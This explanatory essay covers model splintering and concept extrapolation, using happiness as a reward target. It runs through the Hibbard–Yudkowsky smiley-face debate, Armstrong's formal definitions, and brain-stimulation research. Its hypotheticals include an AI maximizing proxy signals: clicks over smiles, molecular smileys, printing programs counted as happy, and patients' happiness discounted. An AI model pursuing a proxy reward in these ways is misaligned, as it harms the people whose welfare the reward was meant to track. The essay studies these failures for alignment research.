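# Model splintering and concept extrapolation applied to human happiness and welfare

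## Learning a concept of happiness from examples

Model splintering occurs when a concept no longer applies clearly in new situations, or in a new model of the world, because features it relied on no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation, the proposed remedy, extends a concept, feature or goal from the situations where people first defined it to more general ones. Both terms are used in AI safety research, chiefly by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, and human happiness is one of Armstrong's main examples. Engineers who want a machine to make people happy need to teach it what happiness is, and the practical way is to give it examples. The examples come from the present world, where people who smile mostly feel good and people who feel good mostly have lives that are going tolerably well. A powerful system may encounter or create situations in which these things no longer go together.

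Human concepts splinter too. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as a stopped heart. The definition worked because a stopped heart was easy to check and came with the other features of death, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and someone whose heart had stopped could recover. A police AI using the old definition would arrest the surgeons. People changed the definition to brain death, and they will have to change it again if medicine ever learns to rebuild brains.

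### How a system learns the label

Suppose engineers collect several thousand short video clips of people, and human raters mark each clip "happy" or "not happy". A program starts with roughly random settings and predicts a label for every clip. A training procedure compares each prediction with the rater's mark and adjusts the settings to bring the predictions closer to the marks. After enough rounds, the predictions match the marks nearly every time, although no one has written down a definition of happiness.

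A *feature* is a property of a situation that a model represents, such as "smiles" or "clicked satisfied". A modern neural network forms its features during training, without engineers choosing them, and it can be hard to find out which ones its outputs depend on. The *training distribution* is the range of situations that supplied the labelled examples, which here might be adults from a few countries who had agreed to sit in front of a camera. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each situation a number, which a system tries to make as high as possible. Engineers can turn the happiness classifier into a reward function by giving a second system, one that acts in the world, a point for every person the classifier marks as happy. This makes the classifier's errors about strange cases much more serious, because they would otherwise be occasional, but the second system's search for the highest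 score may lead it straight to those cases.

A model that agrees with the raters may still have learned a different concept from theirs. A well-known example appears in *Magical Categories* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, who never traced the story to a source and does not vouch for it. In the story, researchers working for the US Army trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network also correctly labelled another 100 photographs that the researchers had kept out of training, but it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the forest photographs on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather. The 100 held-out photographs could not reveal this because they came from the same distribution as the training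 photographs.

Yudkowsky also uses a count to show how little a set of examples narrows down the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images. If a concept is any division of those images into "yes" and "no", there are 2^(2^65536) concepts. Each labelled image at best halves the number that remain, so raters would have to label every possible image to single out one concept by labels alone. A learning algorithm instead selects a concept through its *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, often the simpler ones. That tendency may not match what the raters had in mind. More than one candidate extension of "happy" always fits the labelled examples, and each is called a *reading* of the label.

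### Happiness as a bundle of features

Armstrong expects the readings of "happy" to diverge because, he argues, most descriptive labels pick out a collection of features that tend to occur together, with no single fundamental thing underneath. He compares happiness to the *g* factor in psychology, a measure of intelligence that psychologists define by the correlation between scores on different mental tests. Franklin and colleagues go further and say that every human concept outside mathematics is a collection of this kind. Gold might be an exception, since all gold atoms have the same atomic number. But the argument about happiness only requires that happiness be such a collection, which is easy to believe.

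The bundle, as Armstrong describes it, includes a sense of joy or contentment, the feeling that life is good, genuine smiles, the answer "I am happy" on a survey, and brain chemicals such as serotonin, dopamine and oxytocin. Success, safety and luck usually accompany it. Other features are so universal that hardly anyone would think to list them. Everything that has ever been happy was a biological creature with continuous experience, and was the same individual from one day to the next. Every happy being in the training clips has these features, so the labels don't show whether happiness requires them.

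In some cases, the features in the bundle already occur separately. People with frozen face muscles cannot smile but can certainly be happy. Hardly anyone would hesitate to drop the smile from the concept, because people value the inner state. Anterograde amnesia is a harder case. People with this condition cannot form new lasting memories, so they cannot later recall a delightful afternoon, and happiness may require a continuity that they lack. Armstrong calls this a judgement call, and his own instinct is to widen the concept to include them. A simple program that prints "I am happy" for ever has the survey answer but nothing else from the bundle. Armstrong would give it a separate name, something like "simple algorithmic happiness", and keep it out of the main concept.

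These decisions matter because "happy" is more than a description: people also want more happiness. People redraw descriptive categories to suit their purposes. Nationality, for example, matters a great deal to a historian but hardly at all to a geneticist, who may find eye colour more useful. But a reward function built on happiness uses every boundary that people draw around the concept. If they exclude people with amnesia, the system can freely sacrifice those people's happiness for anything that does score. If they count the printing program as happy, copying it is by far the easiest way for the system to produce what it counts as happiness.

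The bundle also covers several accounts of welfare that philosophers and psychologists have long distinguished. Welfare here means what makes a life go well for the person who lives it. One account equates it with *felt pleasure*, how good an experience feels while it lasts. Another equates it with *life evaluation*, a person's own judgement of how well their life is going. Desire accounts hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. List accounts name several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or asks for them. *Complexity of value*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, uses a long list of this kind by the American philosopher William Frankena as its main evidence. It takes the items at face value, as things that do not reduce to one another and that no page of computer code could capture.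 In ordinary life, people who do well on one account usually do passably on the others, so thousands of clips of cheerful people can fit all the accounts and give no basis for choosing between them.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley-face objection

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines' goals on signs of human happiness, as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. Hibbard thought that any set of laws would be ambiguous, and he pictured a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He wanted machines to have emotions instead, above all love for every human being. Simple machines would first learn to tell happy people from unhappy ones by "human facial expressions, human voices and human body language". Engineers would then "hard-wire the result of this learning as the innate emotional values" of more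 complex machines. Human happiness would reinforce those machines' behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it.

Hibbard's proposal went beyond faces to include predicting people's future happiness and valuing measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, because the deaths of unhappy people might help a machine maximize average happiness. He wanted machines to act like a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where the need is greatest.

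In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of a chapter on AI risk, later published in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In it he quoted Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) replied that a machine capable of this would recognize human expressions better than any human, and that Yudkowsky had no business assuming so poor an implementation. He added that he had never proposed using a network like the one in the tank story, which Yudkowsky told straight after quoting him. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a public statement, Hibbard (2006) objected more sharply that the scenario needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley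 from a face. He took this contradiction as a sign that Yudkowsky preferred drama to reason.

This reply has some force as a complaint about fairness, because Hibbard never proposed to count smiles, and by 2004 he had given up the hard-wired recognition that the draft attacked. But it does not answer the argument, for a reason Yudkowsky (2006) gave on 12 June. Any program can check that two images differ, but sorting them into "counts" and "does not count" as somebody else would wish requires information that is not in the images. Suppose that the training set marks three smiles as positive and various dogs, cats, boats and cars as negative, and the system later comes across a molecular smiley. One rule that fits the training set puts the smiley with the smiles, another leaves it out, and both still fit however powerful the computer is. The smiley looks like an absurd mistake only to someone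 who already knows what the label is for. Yudkowsky points out that a person sorting paintings would say without hesitation that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint.

Hibbard (2006) gave a better answer in a message of 15 June. He argued that people understand one another by constantly relying on shared classifications, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn the human consensus too if its reward for learning classifications was agreement with humans. In his revised design of 2004, one learning process would keep updating its recognition of humans and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward. Another would learn how to act, with the happiness recognized by the first process as its reward. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with "agreement", because a system also learns that label from examples, and tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes!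 Good job!" might satisfy it.

Hibbard's confidence in learning looks better today than it did then. In the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, a later exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, he called doubts about machines learning human values too pessimistic, since humans are good at learning what the people close to them value. Language models have since learned the everyday use of words like "happy" fairly reliably from text. Yudkowsky had cited training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves as a plainly absurd way to make a chess player. Networks that learned from recorded games and self-play, combined with a search procedure, later beat the best human players at Go.

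The dispute continues, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats with approval the point that reducing happiness to a number of smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence. That is true, but it doesn't settle what a given reward function counts. It also helps less in less familiar cases. Hibbard claimed agreement with the human consensus only where a consensus exists, and for some cases there is none to learn. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, the American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal fight. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody who labelled such pictures would have had reason to consider the question. The person with amnesia and the printing program raise the same difficulty for "happy".

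### From the smiley face to concept extrapolation

In a 2011 paper, Peter de Blanc described a related difficulty that he called an ontological crisis. If an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, and the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. Armstrong introduced the term "model splintering" in a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. It covers de Blanc's case and also cases where the model stays the same but the world changes, as it did for death. *Reward splintering* occurs when the splintering concept defines the reward, so that several reward functions fit the training data but conflict elsewhere. Franklin and colleagues also call this value splintering, and they relate model splintering to distribution shift, the machine-learning term for the arrival of data unlike the training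 data.

Armstrong and Gorman went on to found Aligned AI, an Oxford company that worked mainly on concept extrapolation, and the 2023 primer came out of a collaboration between the company and researchers in London and Cambridge. Their approach accepts Yudkowsky's point that the examples fit several readings, and tries to make use of it. A system that has learned from videos of happy people should first generate the different readings that fit, among them "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people". Ordinary training settles on one reading without indicating which, so Armstrong counts it as progress if the right one is even among the candidates. The system then has to choose between the readings, for instance by asking people which they meant, or combine them in a cautious mix. Maximizing a mix of these two would produce many videos of happy people, but also many happy people. Armstrong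 has concentrated on generating the readings, partly because a system cannot choose a reading it has not generated, and partly because he doubts that a concept such as liberty has a single correct extension.

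## How a reward for happiness comes apart in new situations

A system must detect that the label "happy" can be interpreted in more than one way before it can generate those interpretations. Armstrong's 2020 post provides definitions for this purpose. They describe what happens when a system replaces one imperfect model of the world with another, and include a test for whether a reward that was clear in the old model is still clear in the new one.

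Armstrong thinks theoretical work on learning often overlooks the important moment when a learner moves from one model of the world to another. Such work often starts from an ideal model that contains every possible world, and examines how well a real system approximates it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations, could move from classical to quantum physics without treating the change as special. It would shift some probability from one set of programs to another, as it does after every observation. In morality, he adds, nobody has an ideal to approximate, or at least not one that engineers could write into a machine. People start with rules of thumb for familiar situations and extend them when something new turns up, so he wanted a formal account of how to extend them.

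### Models, refinements and refactorings

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}, where F is the set of features. A feature can be true or false, like "the person smiled", or it can take a number, like a temperature. It can also have no value in some situations. For example, white light has no height, and someone who never saw a survey has no answer to it.

E is the set of environments, or combinations of feature values, in which the model is supposed to work. For Newtonian mechanics, E excludes speeds close to that of light. For a happiness classifier, E might include only adults who agreed to sit in front of a camera.

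Q is a set of probabilities that connect some facts about a situation with others. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that a situation belongs to the group E₁, given that it belongs to the group E₂. Q doesn't have to cover every pair of groups. For example, the ideal gas law gives a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and amount, but not its pressure from its volume alone.

A reward function R uses the features in F to assign a number to each environment in E, so it depends on how the system models the world. A reward for happiness therefore rewards whichever feature represents happiness in that model. If the model changes, the reward has to be translated to fit the new one.

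A *refinement* of M is a new model M′ = {F′, E′, Q′} that covers everything M covered, at least as well. A map q takes some of the new environments, a subset called E′₀, to the old ones, and every old environment has at least one new environment mapped to it. The map usually drops details that only the new model includes. Suppose the old model included only whether a person clicked "happy", and the new one also includes the person's mood. Then q sends both "clicked happy in a good mood" and "clicked happy in a bad mood", which are different environments in E′, to "clicked happy". Once q has carried its predictions back to the old environments, Q′ must do no worse than Q by some standard of accuracy and simplicity, which Armstrong leaves open. E′ may also contain environments with no counterpart in the old model, and these cause most of the problems.

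A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R′ on the new model with R′(e′) = R(q(e′)) for every e′ in E′₀. It assigns the same reward as R to each situation the old model covered, and it can assign any reward to the others.

Armstrong illustrates this with a toy case from Yudkowsky. A factory handles red cubes, which are smooth and dark, and blue eggs, which are furry and glow. The old model records only colour, and the reward is one point for each red object. The new model adds texture, shape and glow. Counting smooth objects, cubes or dark objects is now a refactoring of the old reward, and so is any weighted sum of the four features with weights that add up to 1. One very odd refactoring gives a point for being a cube, half a point for being smooth and half a point for being dark, and takes away a point for being red. A red cube still scores 1 and a blue egg still scores 0. A red, furry,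 glowing egg would score −1, while the simple count of red objects would give it 1. But as long as the factory contains no such egg, all the rules give the same scores, and adding the new features has done no harm. Even a robot that could see only colour would sort correctly with the odd rule, because it could predict from Q that a red object is also a smooth, dark cube.

If one furry red cube is added to a billion ordinary red cubes and a trillion blue eggs, counting red objects and counting smooth ones give different answers, and the ambiguity is genuine. But refactorings also disagree when the new object is another ordinary red cube, even though it is no different from the old ones, because "count the red objects, except that one" still gives all the old objects their old scores. They would disagree even if the engineers simply kept the factory running for a few more seconds.

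To avoid this, Armstrong considers only *natural* refactorings, which match the old reward at least approximately on E′₀ and can be defined simply in terms of the new features. The refinement M′ *splinters* R when natural refactorings of R disagree by more than a negligible amount. For a reward based on happiness, each natural refactoring is an interpretation of "happy". The concept "happy" also splinters if a reward of one point for each happy person would splinter.

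In a more technical post, Armstrong rewords the test slightly to say that a reward splinters unless it has exactly one natural refactoring, which also covers concepts with no successor. In episode *18* of the podcast AXRP (2022), an interview with Daniel Filan, he gives the example of "air" and "fire" as elements in ancient Greek physics. They correspond to nothing in modern physics, although the prediction that a rock tossed into a pond will sink still holds. "Temperature", by contrast, has at least two successors, a quantity in thermodynamics and the sensation of feeling hot or cold.

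### The click and the smile

*Reward splintering for AI design*, a later post by Armstrong, applies these ideas to happiness. In its example, an AI interacts with people one at a time, and each person then clicks either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". The engineers give a reward of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The model starts with three features: what the AI did, what the person clicked, and the reward. In the training data the click and the reward always match.

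The AI then starts to record whether people arrive in a good mood. Its predictions improve, since cheerful people are presumably more likely to click "happy". The reward doesn't change, because some cheerful people leave disappointed, and rewarding good moods on arrival would therefore get many of the training examples wrong.

Next, the AI starts to record smiles. In the training data, it finds that people smiled in almost exactly the cases that earned a reward. The engineers may therefore have wanted clicks, or smiles, which the clicks were meant to record, or some mixture of the two. The reward has not splintered yet, because on all the data so far an AI that produces more of one also produces more of the other.

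The reward splinters when the AI encounters people who smile or click but don't do both. Some leave in a good mood before they reach the survey. Others are bored and click at random.

| Situation | Reward if clicks count | Reward if smiles count |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles and clicks "happy" (training) | 1 | 1 |
| Doesn't smile and clicks "disappointed" (training) | 0 | 0 |
| Smiles and leaves without clicking (new) | 0 | 1 |
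| Is bored and clicks "happy" at random (new) | 1 | 0 |

The two rules now lead to different behaviour. An AI that maximizes clicks has a reason to put the survey in front of bored people in a queue, while one that maximizes smiles has no reason to run a survey.

This example depends on the word "approximately" in the definition of a natural refactoring. The engineers computed the training rewards from clicks, so clicks match the rewards perfectly, while smiles match them almost perfectly. If the definition required an exact match, counting clicks would be the only refactoring and the AI would never detect a problem. Yet Armstrong considers a smile a much more reliable sign of happiness than an answer to a survey. On AXRP, he says more generally that the interpretation on which a system only has to produce the rewarded signal will always fit the training data best. He believes, though he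 says he has not proved it, that the interpretation people want fits the data almost as well. A system with a good model of the world could connect videos of happy people with actual happy people much more easily than with stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons.

The order in which the AI learns can also hide the ambiguity. Suppose it is deployed recording only clicks and starts recording smiles a year later. By then it has scored thousands of situations in which smiles and clicks differ, always by clicks. If it compares its new model with its previous one, it finds only one natural refactoring, which is to keep counting clicks. The original training data also supports counting smiles, so Armstrong wants the AI to compare its new model directly with the training environment. That seems right, since the extra year of scores came from the AI's own rule rather than from people.

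### Two goals that never met in training

The click and the smile are two possible explanations of the same reward. A reward can also splinter when two features both matter but never occurred together in training. Armstrong imagines an AI that is both a police officer and a social worker, with the goal of making people happy and enforcing the law. Each training example has either a person answering the survey or a law to enforce, and the AI earns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

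Suppose the AI then arrests a thief, hands him the survey, and he clicks "disappointed". If the reward adds the two goals together, the AI earns 1. If the AI has to satisfy both, it earns 0. It earns 1 if law enforcement takes priority and 0 if happiness does. The training data don't determine the reward even when both goals are met. If a shopkeeper gets her stolen goods back and clicks "happy", the AI earns 2 under the additive rule and 1 under the others. All four rules fit the training data perfectly, and none looks contrived.

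The missing information here is how much happiness is worth relative to law enforcement, and more evidence about what happiness is would not help much with that. People often have no such exchange rate themselves. On AXRP, Armstrong says that the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined for anyone who has not worked it out, and that they could arrive at several different answers. He finds it reassuring that most of these answers do not lead to a world without art or a world without people.

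Learning more can also reduce the splintering. The police AI might develop a further feature, human approval, and notice that its programmers approve when people say they are happy and when the law is enforced. Both would then be special cases of approval, and the AI could infer a more general reward that also covers the case of the thief, whose arrest the programmers would presumably approve of. Armstrong calls this reconvergence.

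Human ideas sometimes reconverge in a similar way. Armstrong's example on AXRP is legal equality, which people built from many feelings about fairness that conflicted depending on how someone told the story. The concept is much simpler than those feelings and leaves some of them out, but it has been a great success. He also thinks that if people started again from the same feelings, they might arrive at something quite different. So even when a new concept unites the old ones, other concepts might also be able to unite them.

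A further problem in the happiness case is that approval is just another feature that happened to accompany success in training, and it can diverge from happiness as easily as clicks can from smiles. Yudkowsky had raised the same worry about Hibbard's use of human agreement. An AI that adopts approval as its goal resolves the conflict between its two goals partly by no longer aiming at happiness. That may be acceptable for a police officer, but for a system meant to improve people's lives, whether it is acceptable would depend greatly on whose approval counted and how well informed they were.

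The system's own actions can also break the correlation between features, as when a powerful police AI becomes able to change the laws it enforces.

### Describing happiness and pursuing it

When a concept splinters, people can widen it, narrow it or replace it with several new ones. If the concept is only for description, they have a fairly clear standard for choosing, which is whether the new labels give more accurate predictions, or similar predictions with less computation. Armstrong suspects that there are equations for the best choice, given the situations a system is likely to meet and its computing power. Splitting a descriptive concept in two also loses very little. A psychologist who decides that people with anterograde amnesia have a different kind of happiness can put both kinds in the model and go on studying them.

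Deciding which kinds of happiness count can do harm, because a reward function has to assign a number to each kind. Suppose the reward is one point for each happy person, and the staff of a hospital ward keep forty patients with amnesia happy. The system could move the staff elsewhere, which would make five other people happy and the forty patients miserable. If the patients' happiness counts, the move lowers the reward by 35 points, and the system leaves the staff where they are. If somebody has decided that the patients lack "true happiness", the move raises the reward by 5 points. Both versions of the system could represent every fact about the ward in the same way, including how the patients feel from minute to minute. Formally, F′, E′ and Q′ could be identical, so improving the system's predictions would not reveal a mistake in the reward.

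Rights raise the same problem. Armstrong points out on AXRP that human rights have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else happens to be clear, and that some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and fetuses, where it is less clear. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, a biologist could classify them as human or non-human without hurting them, but a legal classification could deny them rights.

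He also asks how badly things would have gone if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. Honour would have seemed a single, definite thing to Homer's contemporaries, but the concept has since split into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, vengeance, a code of conduct and several other things that have little to do with one another. Using modern concepts instead would not solve the problem, because they will splinter too. Happiness has already begun to splinter, as the rival accounts of welfare suggest.

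Homer needed a good way to extend his concept, and Armstrong suggests several for happiness. People can ask why they value it, which leads them to drop the smile from the concept and keep the feeling. They can also draw on their *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting them to be consistent, simple or respectful of individuals. Sometimes meta-preferences favor different extensions depending on how somebody presents the question. Armstrong thinks people should then accept that there are several legitimate extensions and that no further learning will reduce them to one. Some cases still seem easy to him, and he is confident that statues of happy people should not count.

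### How much work the word "natural" does

The formal definitions are precise except for the word "natural", which they rely on heavily. Armstrong admits this and calls the terms in his definition "weaselly". He does not specify how simple a refactoring has to be or how close "approximately" is. Simplicity also depends on which features a system uses. For example, he notes that it makes a big difference whether a new feature is the temperature or the divergence from a standard temperature, although each is easy to calculate from the other.

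Filan develops this point on AXRP with the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps growing. Suppose somebody wants a high bank balance. We could read this as a preference for a high balance always, or for a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Both readings fit everything the person has done so far. Since the blockchain keeps reaching new lengths, there is always another such reading under which the preference is about to reverse. The difficulty resembles an old puzzle about induction, in which every emerald seen so far fits "green until next year and blue afterwards" as well as it fits "green".

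Armstrong agrees that model splintering in this sense happens all the time and that the number of possible extensions is huge and growing, but he says the number of useful and acceptable ones is not. He argues that there would normally be some sign that a person's preference was going to reverse, such as a remark that they planned to cash out on a certain date. Without such evidence, he would ignore the possibility of a reversal, as people do in ordinary predictions about emeralds.

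Filan then asks how a system would know which new features are relevant. A longer blockchain is irrelevant to how much somebody's happiness matters, while everyone losing consciousness would be extremely relevant. Armstrong replies that human judgement is very clear about the difference. That is true, but it doesn't explain how to get that judgement into the definition. A preference for simple rules can't do this alone. "Clicks count, provided the blockchain is short" and "clicks count, provided the person is conscious" both add a condition that every training example satisfied, so the preference counts against both, even though people would want to keep the second.

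Armstrong suggests averaging over the possible readings so that the strange ones cancel out. A reading on which human life suddenly stops mattering and one on which it suddenly matters twice as much average to no change. Filan points out that "value it as before" and "value it the opposite way" average to zero, so the system would stop caring about anything. The result depends on which readings are included and how they are weighted, so something has to determine the weights first. Armstrong accepts the comparison with induction and names a few sources for the weights. Complexity helps a little, though he doesn't want to rely on it. Human values in general don't reverse for no reason, so it would be surprising if one of them did. People would also say no if asked whether they wanted their values to reverse when the blockchain grew.

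That last source looks the most promising. People often talk about consciousness, fear losing it and plan around it, while hardly anyone treats the length of a blockchain as morally important. This evidence could help us choose between the two conditions on clicks when simplicity cannot.

Armstrong sketches a program that would score each candidate extension on several criteria, including simplicity, not reversing at random, and agreement with people's estimated meta-preferences, and then look for the best overall score. He is also willing to write "don't assume that values reverse for no reason" into the program by hand and test whether it works. Programmers already build value judgements into their code, often without realizing it. For example, a programmer whose filter treats list articles as likely clickbait has made a judgement about what is good for readers.

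However, a blanket rule against contrived exceptions would exclude some correct ones. A reader of the 2020 post imagined that the factory manager keeps one red cube and one blue egg in a display case for visitors. The definition excludes refactorings like "Sort all the red cubes except that one", but here that refactoring is correct. Happiness has similar exceptions. Someone at a funeral may not want a machine to cheer them up, and a system would need to represent a lot about funerals to distinguish this exception from an arbitrary one.

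### New situations, new features and matters of degree

Another commenter on the 2020 post, who had written a paper on related failures, objected that Armstrong had conflated two problems. Suppose that engineers train a classifier to tell cats from dogs, using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, and it learns to distinguish them by colour. If somebody then shows it a white cat, the situation has changed, but the classifier's features and probabilities are the same as before. The commenter would use "model splintering" only for cases in which a system revises its own model, and would treat unfamiliar situations as something that happens to a system.

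Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since the same remedies might work for both problems. The commenter replied that it matters for prevention. Engineers can protect a system from strange situations by controlling its surroundings or teaching it to detect them, but preventing dangerous revisions means changing the learning system itself. The commenter agreed that once the trouble had started, the remedies might be much the same, such as switching the system off. Armstrong said he was most interested in what a system could do for itself at that point, ideally without being switched off.

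The formal definitions cover both problems. One kind of refinement in Armstrong's technical post keeps the features the same and only enlarges the set of environments, which is what happens when the white cat arrives. But the commenter's point about prevention still matters in practice. The commenter recommended defining the reward only in terms of things that no revision will change, such as the readings of particular physical sensors. For the happiness AI, that would mean defining the reward as the signal from the survey button. Such a reward would never splinter, however much the AI learned, but it would also commit the AI permanently to pursuing clicks. This stability is useful if the sensor measures what people want, but no sensor can do that for happiness.

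A later post, *Beyond the human training distribution*, describes model splintering as going beyond the real and imagined situations over which people have firm or vague preferences, rather than beyond the machine's training data. This helps distinguish mistakes that people can correct from questions they haven't settled, a difference the cat example blurs. People can correct a classifier that mistakes a white cat for a dog, but they may have no settled answer about a person with amnesia, and more labels in that case might only record their confusion.

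A commenter on *Reward splintering for AI design* suggested, drawing on a theory of how the neocortex works, that features apply by degrees rather than being simply present or absent. A situation might match a desirable feature at 84% and an undesirable one at 52%. The reward would not line up exactly with any feature, and the system would pursue whatever had come to seem desirable. The commenter thought this somewhat resembled model splintering but doubted it was the same thing, because such conflicts between features can arise even when the situation hasn't changed.

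The formalism can handle graded features because a feature can take any number as its value, such as 0.3 for a faint smile. If a situation that mixes good and bad occurs in the training data, its label shows how people weighed the two, at least in that case. Splintering begins when there is no label and plausible ways of weighing the good against the bad give different results. When features apply by degrees, though, there may be no sharp point at which this happens. Armstrong seems comfortable with that. He told the first commenter that detecting unfamiliar situations is a matter of degree, and on AXRP he describes a continuum from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a complete change in a system's model of what the world consists of.

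Armstrong has his own doubts about the formalism. *Generalised models*, a short sequence of posts that begins with the 2020 one, rebuilds it in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. This version can compare models that match only imperfectly, such as Newtonian physics and relativity, by carrying probabilities from one to the other and measuring how well they agree. Armstrong's slides, hosted by the Topos Institute, list its weak points: features and improvements to the probabilities don't fit well into the category theory, transitions between models are not so easy to understand, and the framework has "easy universality". He explains on AXRP that a framework general enough to describe almost any change of model can describe concept extrapolation succeeding or failing equally easily, so it gives little indication of which to expect. He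 says he built it mainly to be sure that such a framework existed, and isn't certain that it is useful except as a tool for thinking.

One can easily construct a world in which extrapolation works by defining the underlying reality in terms of the concept and treating everyday uses of the concept as approximations to it. The concept then has a correct extension from the start. Physics mostly turned out to be like this. Armstrong does not think human values are, because nobody built them from a single well-defined function. He says that how far they can be extended is much more a question for experiment than for theory.

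## When felt pleasure separates from the rest of welfare

Surgeons and drug researchers can already separate some of the features that the word "happy" combines. An electric current in the right part of the brain can make someone smile, feel elated or press a button all day, whether or not anything in their life has gone well. Unlike the factory or the survey button, these cases have been measured, though patchily. Researchers usually counted button presses and sometimes asked how the stimulation felt, but hardly ever asked how the person thought their life was going.

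### Working for an electric current

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist in Donald Hebb's laboratory in Montreal, put an electrode in a rat's brain and let the rat walk around an open field. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Olds (2024), he pressed a hand-held button to give the rat a quarter of a second of current, and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had last received current. Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student, then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever, and the rats pressed it again and again. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, X-rays suggested that the tip of the first electrode was in or near the septal area, a small region deep in the forebrain, but nobody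 definitively verified the electrode's location.

Many other places in the brain turned out to have the same effect. In one early survey of 76 points in the rat brain, rats stimulated themselves at 36 and avoided the current at 11. *Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats will even pursue stimulation of one major pathway in preference to food and water. The rats that ignored their food got more of the stimulation they worked for, but less of what they needed to stay alive. The experimenters had recorded only where the rats went and how often they pressed. Nobody had measured how the current felt, although it was natural to call such places pleasure centres.

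Brain stimulation can give people pleasure without doing much for their illness. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes in patients' brains in the 1950s because he believed that schizophrenia was a disorder of emotion. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that his patients felt pleasure when he stimulated the septal area, but that the treatment did not work well and the early operations often led to complications such as infections and seizures.

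Heath's work was also abusive. In 1963 his group published an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers gave him a lever and a button that stimulated sites they had labelled "rewarding" or "aversive", and kept changing which site each one controlled. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* uses the experiment as a clear example of mind control. *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* describes how Heath also tried to "eliminate" homosexuality by stimulating a man's reward system during sex with a woman. Heath treated the man's sexuality as an illness and exposed psychiatric patients to dangerous surgery for little benefit. The patients' reports are also less reliable because the patients depended on a doctor who had a theory to prove.

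Some of Heath's results count against the idea that people press a button to stimulate their brains only for pleasure. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* describes two patients and concludes that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for other reasons. One patient most often chose a site that made him feel he was about to recall a memory. He found this frustrating, but he kept pressing to try to bring the memory into focus.

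### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has an account of reward that can explain behaviour like this. He distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure a reward gives when it arrives, from *wanting*, the pull that makes an animal or person go after it. Wanting in this sense is more basic than a considered desire. Someone who has decided to quit smoking can still feel pulled towards a packet of cigarettes on the table. People normally want what they like, so the two are hard to tell apart, but Berridge argues that they depend on different brain systems.

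To test this, he needed a measure of liking that did not depend on how hard an animal worked, so he used facial expressions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips normally when somebody put sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

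Berridge and Elliot Valenstein also tested whether stimulating the brain with electrodes makes food more pleasant. Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat eagerly, and rats will also press a lever to stimulate it. If the current made food more pleasant, the rats should have licked their lips more when they tasted sugar with the current on. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust.

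A rat may therefore press a lever because each burst of current makes it want the next one, even if none of them feels good. *Dopamine and Beyond* describes a "priming effect" that fits this explanation: a rat that has just received strong stimulation works harder for more. Heath's best-known patient, the man whose sexuality Heath tried to change, pressed his button more than a thousand times in one session and protested when the staff took it away. Heath wrote that the current gave the man pleasure, but Berridge points out that the reports describe arousal and an urge to continue, and never quote him saying how good it felt.

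A rat's face is only indirect evidence of what the rat feels, if it feels anything. *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (Lamb, Preston and colleagues, 1991) describes an experiment with five human volunteers who had previously injected heroin. A light came on briefly after every 100 presses of a lever, and after 3,000 presses the volunteer received an injection. The injection was the same every weekday for a week, either a set dose of morphine or a placebo. The volunteers also rated how much they liked the drug and tried to identify it.

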